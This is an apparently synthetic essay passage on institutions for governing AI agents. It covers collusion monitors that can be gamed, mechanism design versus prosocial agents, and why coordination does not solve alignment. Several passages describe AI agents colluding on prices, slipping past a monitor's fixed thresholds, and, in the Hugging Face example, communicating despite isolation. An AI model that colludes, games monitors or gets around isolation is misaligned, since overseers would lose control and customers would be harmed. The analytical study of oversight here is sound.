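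A rule can also fail because its monitor checks for the wrong things. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Oracle checks for concentrated markets, specialised firms, simultaneous changes in output and outputs that stay unusually similar. Suppose both firms slowly cut their output of both products by a quarter. The price of each product would rise from $63.33 to $72.50 and the firms' profits by about 10%, but their market shares would stay the same. The Oracle would probably miss this traditional kind of cartel, and the experiment's grades would record no collusion. Nothing indicates that the firms tried this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do warn that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and a strong incentive to avoid fines would give a firm good reason to look for behaviour the monitor doesn't detect.

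Fixed thresholds can also lead to fines for innocent firms. If each firm's more expensive product cost $70 to make instead of $50, even competing firms would specialise completely, because neither could profitably make the product that its rival made for $40. An Oracle set up for the old costs would fine them even though they were competing.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for AI institutions, which cover shared contributions, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent judgement, correction of errors, human direction and revision of the rules. He also gives other examples of rules that backfire. To encourage contributions, a journal for AI researchers could require an agent's operator to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting its own, but operators could then trade superficial reviews. If the journal promoted its most successful reviewers to editors,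 established reviewers could gain control and favour work like their own. Törnberg suggests independent appeals and reviews of the reviews, but accepts that appeals can reproduce the same biases. He runs an experimental journal of this kind, MoltJournal, so he has some stake in the idea.

Suspending an agent is a weak penalty because its operator can replace it. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for their agents and keep records of which models they used. This makes fines harder to escape, but it requires every market or journal to know who is behind each agent, which reduces privacy and may keep small operators out.

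### Cases that no rule can distinguish

Like the courier's contract, the Oracle that fines competing firms after their costs change goes wrong because its designer didn't foresee the case. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome. The paper's abstract says it proves that when contracts can't distinguish every relevant situation, there is always some loss of welfare that no common mechanism can remove. Huang and colleagues therefore want prosocial agents, which give some weight to other people's welfare, as well as good rules.

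Suppose lab A's agent can run a job quickly, which is worth 6 to lab A, or slowly, which is worth 5. In one week out of ten, the quick method ruins an experiment worth 20 to lab B. Only lab A's agent can tell which weeks those are, and nobody can trace the damage afterwards.

| Arrangement | Average total value per week |
|---|---|
| Always allow the quick method | 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 |
| Always forbid it | 5 |
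| Use it only in safe weeks | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 |

A rule that allowed the quick method only in safe weeks would be useless with a loyal agent, which would say that every week was safe. The best enforceable rule is therefore a ban on the quick method, which yields 0.9 a week less than the ideal of 5.9. But an agent that gave lab B's losses a weight of more than 1/20 would choose the slow method in dangerous weeks without being forced to, so leaving the decision to that agent would achieve the ideal.

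The proof doesn't show that the loss is large in practice. If the danger arose in one week out of 100, simply allowing the quick method would lose only 0.19 a week. In many settings, better monitoring may be easier than changing the agents.

Encouraging agents to be prosocial also works only if users or model providers are willing to do it, and real incentives may discourage them. *CoopEval* (2026) raises this objection and tests six models in four social dilemmas under four families of cooperation mechanisms, including mediation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that without such a mechanism, recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they were allowed to reason first.

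Agents that pursue the group's welfare can also allocate resources badly. In Abdullah X's commons with no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini allocated computing power almost perfectly when each agent served its own principal, with an efficiency of 0.997. When the agents' goal was total welfare, efficiency fell to 0.825, because some agents requested enough to cover the whole group's needs. When several did this at once, the computing power went to the wrong tasks. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis, but it suggests that prosocial agents also need rules about who does what.

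Rules can also give people a reason to use prosocial agents. Lab A loses only 0.1 a week on average by using an agent that spares lab B's experiments, and lab B gains 2. The owner of the cluster could admit only agents that had passed a test for this kind of restraint. That rule would be an institution, but it would enforce a standard for each agent.

### What coordination leaves unsolved

Institutions might eventually solve most problems between agents without addressing the central problem of individual alignment. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment*, a post on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, argues this against a claim that advanced AI systems would have to solve alignment to work together. It identifies two open problems that coordination doesn't normally involve: how to create a mind and shape what it ends up wanting, and how to oversee a mind more capable than one's own.

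An agent that hands work to copies of itself is at least as capable as they are, so it can supervise them with ordinary checks. Independent agents with different goals can rely on reputations and legal systems, and also on tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of what code another agent is running. People cooperated long before they had a good theory of human values. AI systems could gain nearly all the benefits of coordination in the same way, without learning how to give a new and more capable system the right goals. The closest exception is an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself, because it then faces the problem that human developers already face. Even then, according to the post, an agent that only follows instructions might build the successor without caring what the successor wanted.

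An agent's goals affect whether an institution can deter it from misbehaving, though Pierucci and colleagues would reply that a good enough institution makes those goals unimportant because misbehaviour becomes unprofitable. A fine deters a pricing agent that is trying to make money for its firm. It doesn't deter an agent that cares only about market share, or one that has decided to harm the firm's customers, because the fine comes out of profits that the agent doesn't value. Fines therefore rely on the agent already being fairly well aligned with the principal who pays them.

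Suspension doesn't have this weakness, because a firm that can't produce anything can't collude, whatever its agent's goals are. But suspension works only if the monitor notices the problem in time and the agent can't get around the block. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. As agents become more capable than the programs that monitor them, restrictions become less reliable, and safety depends more on what the agents would do without them.

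Some researchers try to connect the individual and group levels by asking which features of a single agent make its interactions with others safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes finding out how particular properties cause good or bad outcomes in groups, then testing individual agents for those properties. One candidate is an agent's tendency to follow the majority. A developer could measure this tendency before release and train the agent to reduce it, and a regulator could set a limit on it.
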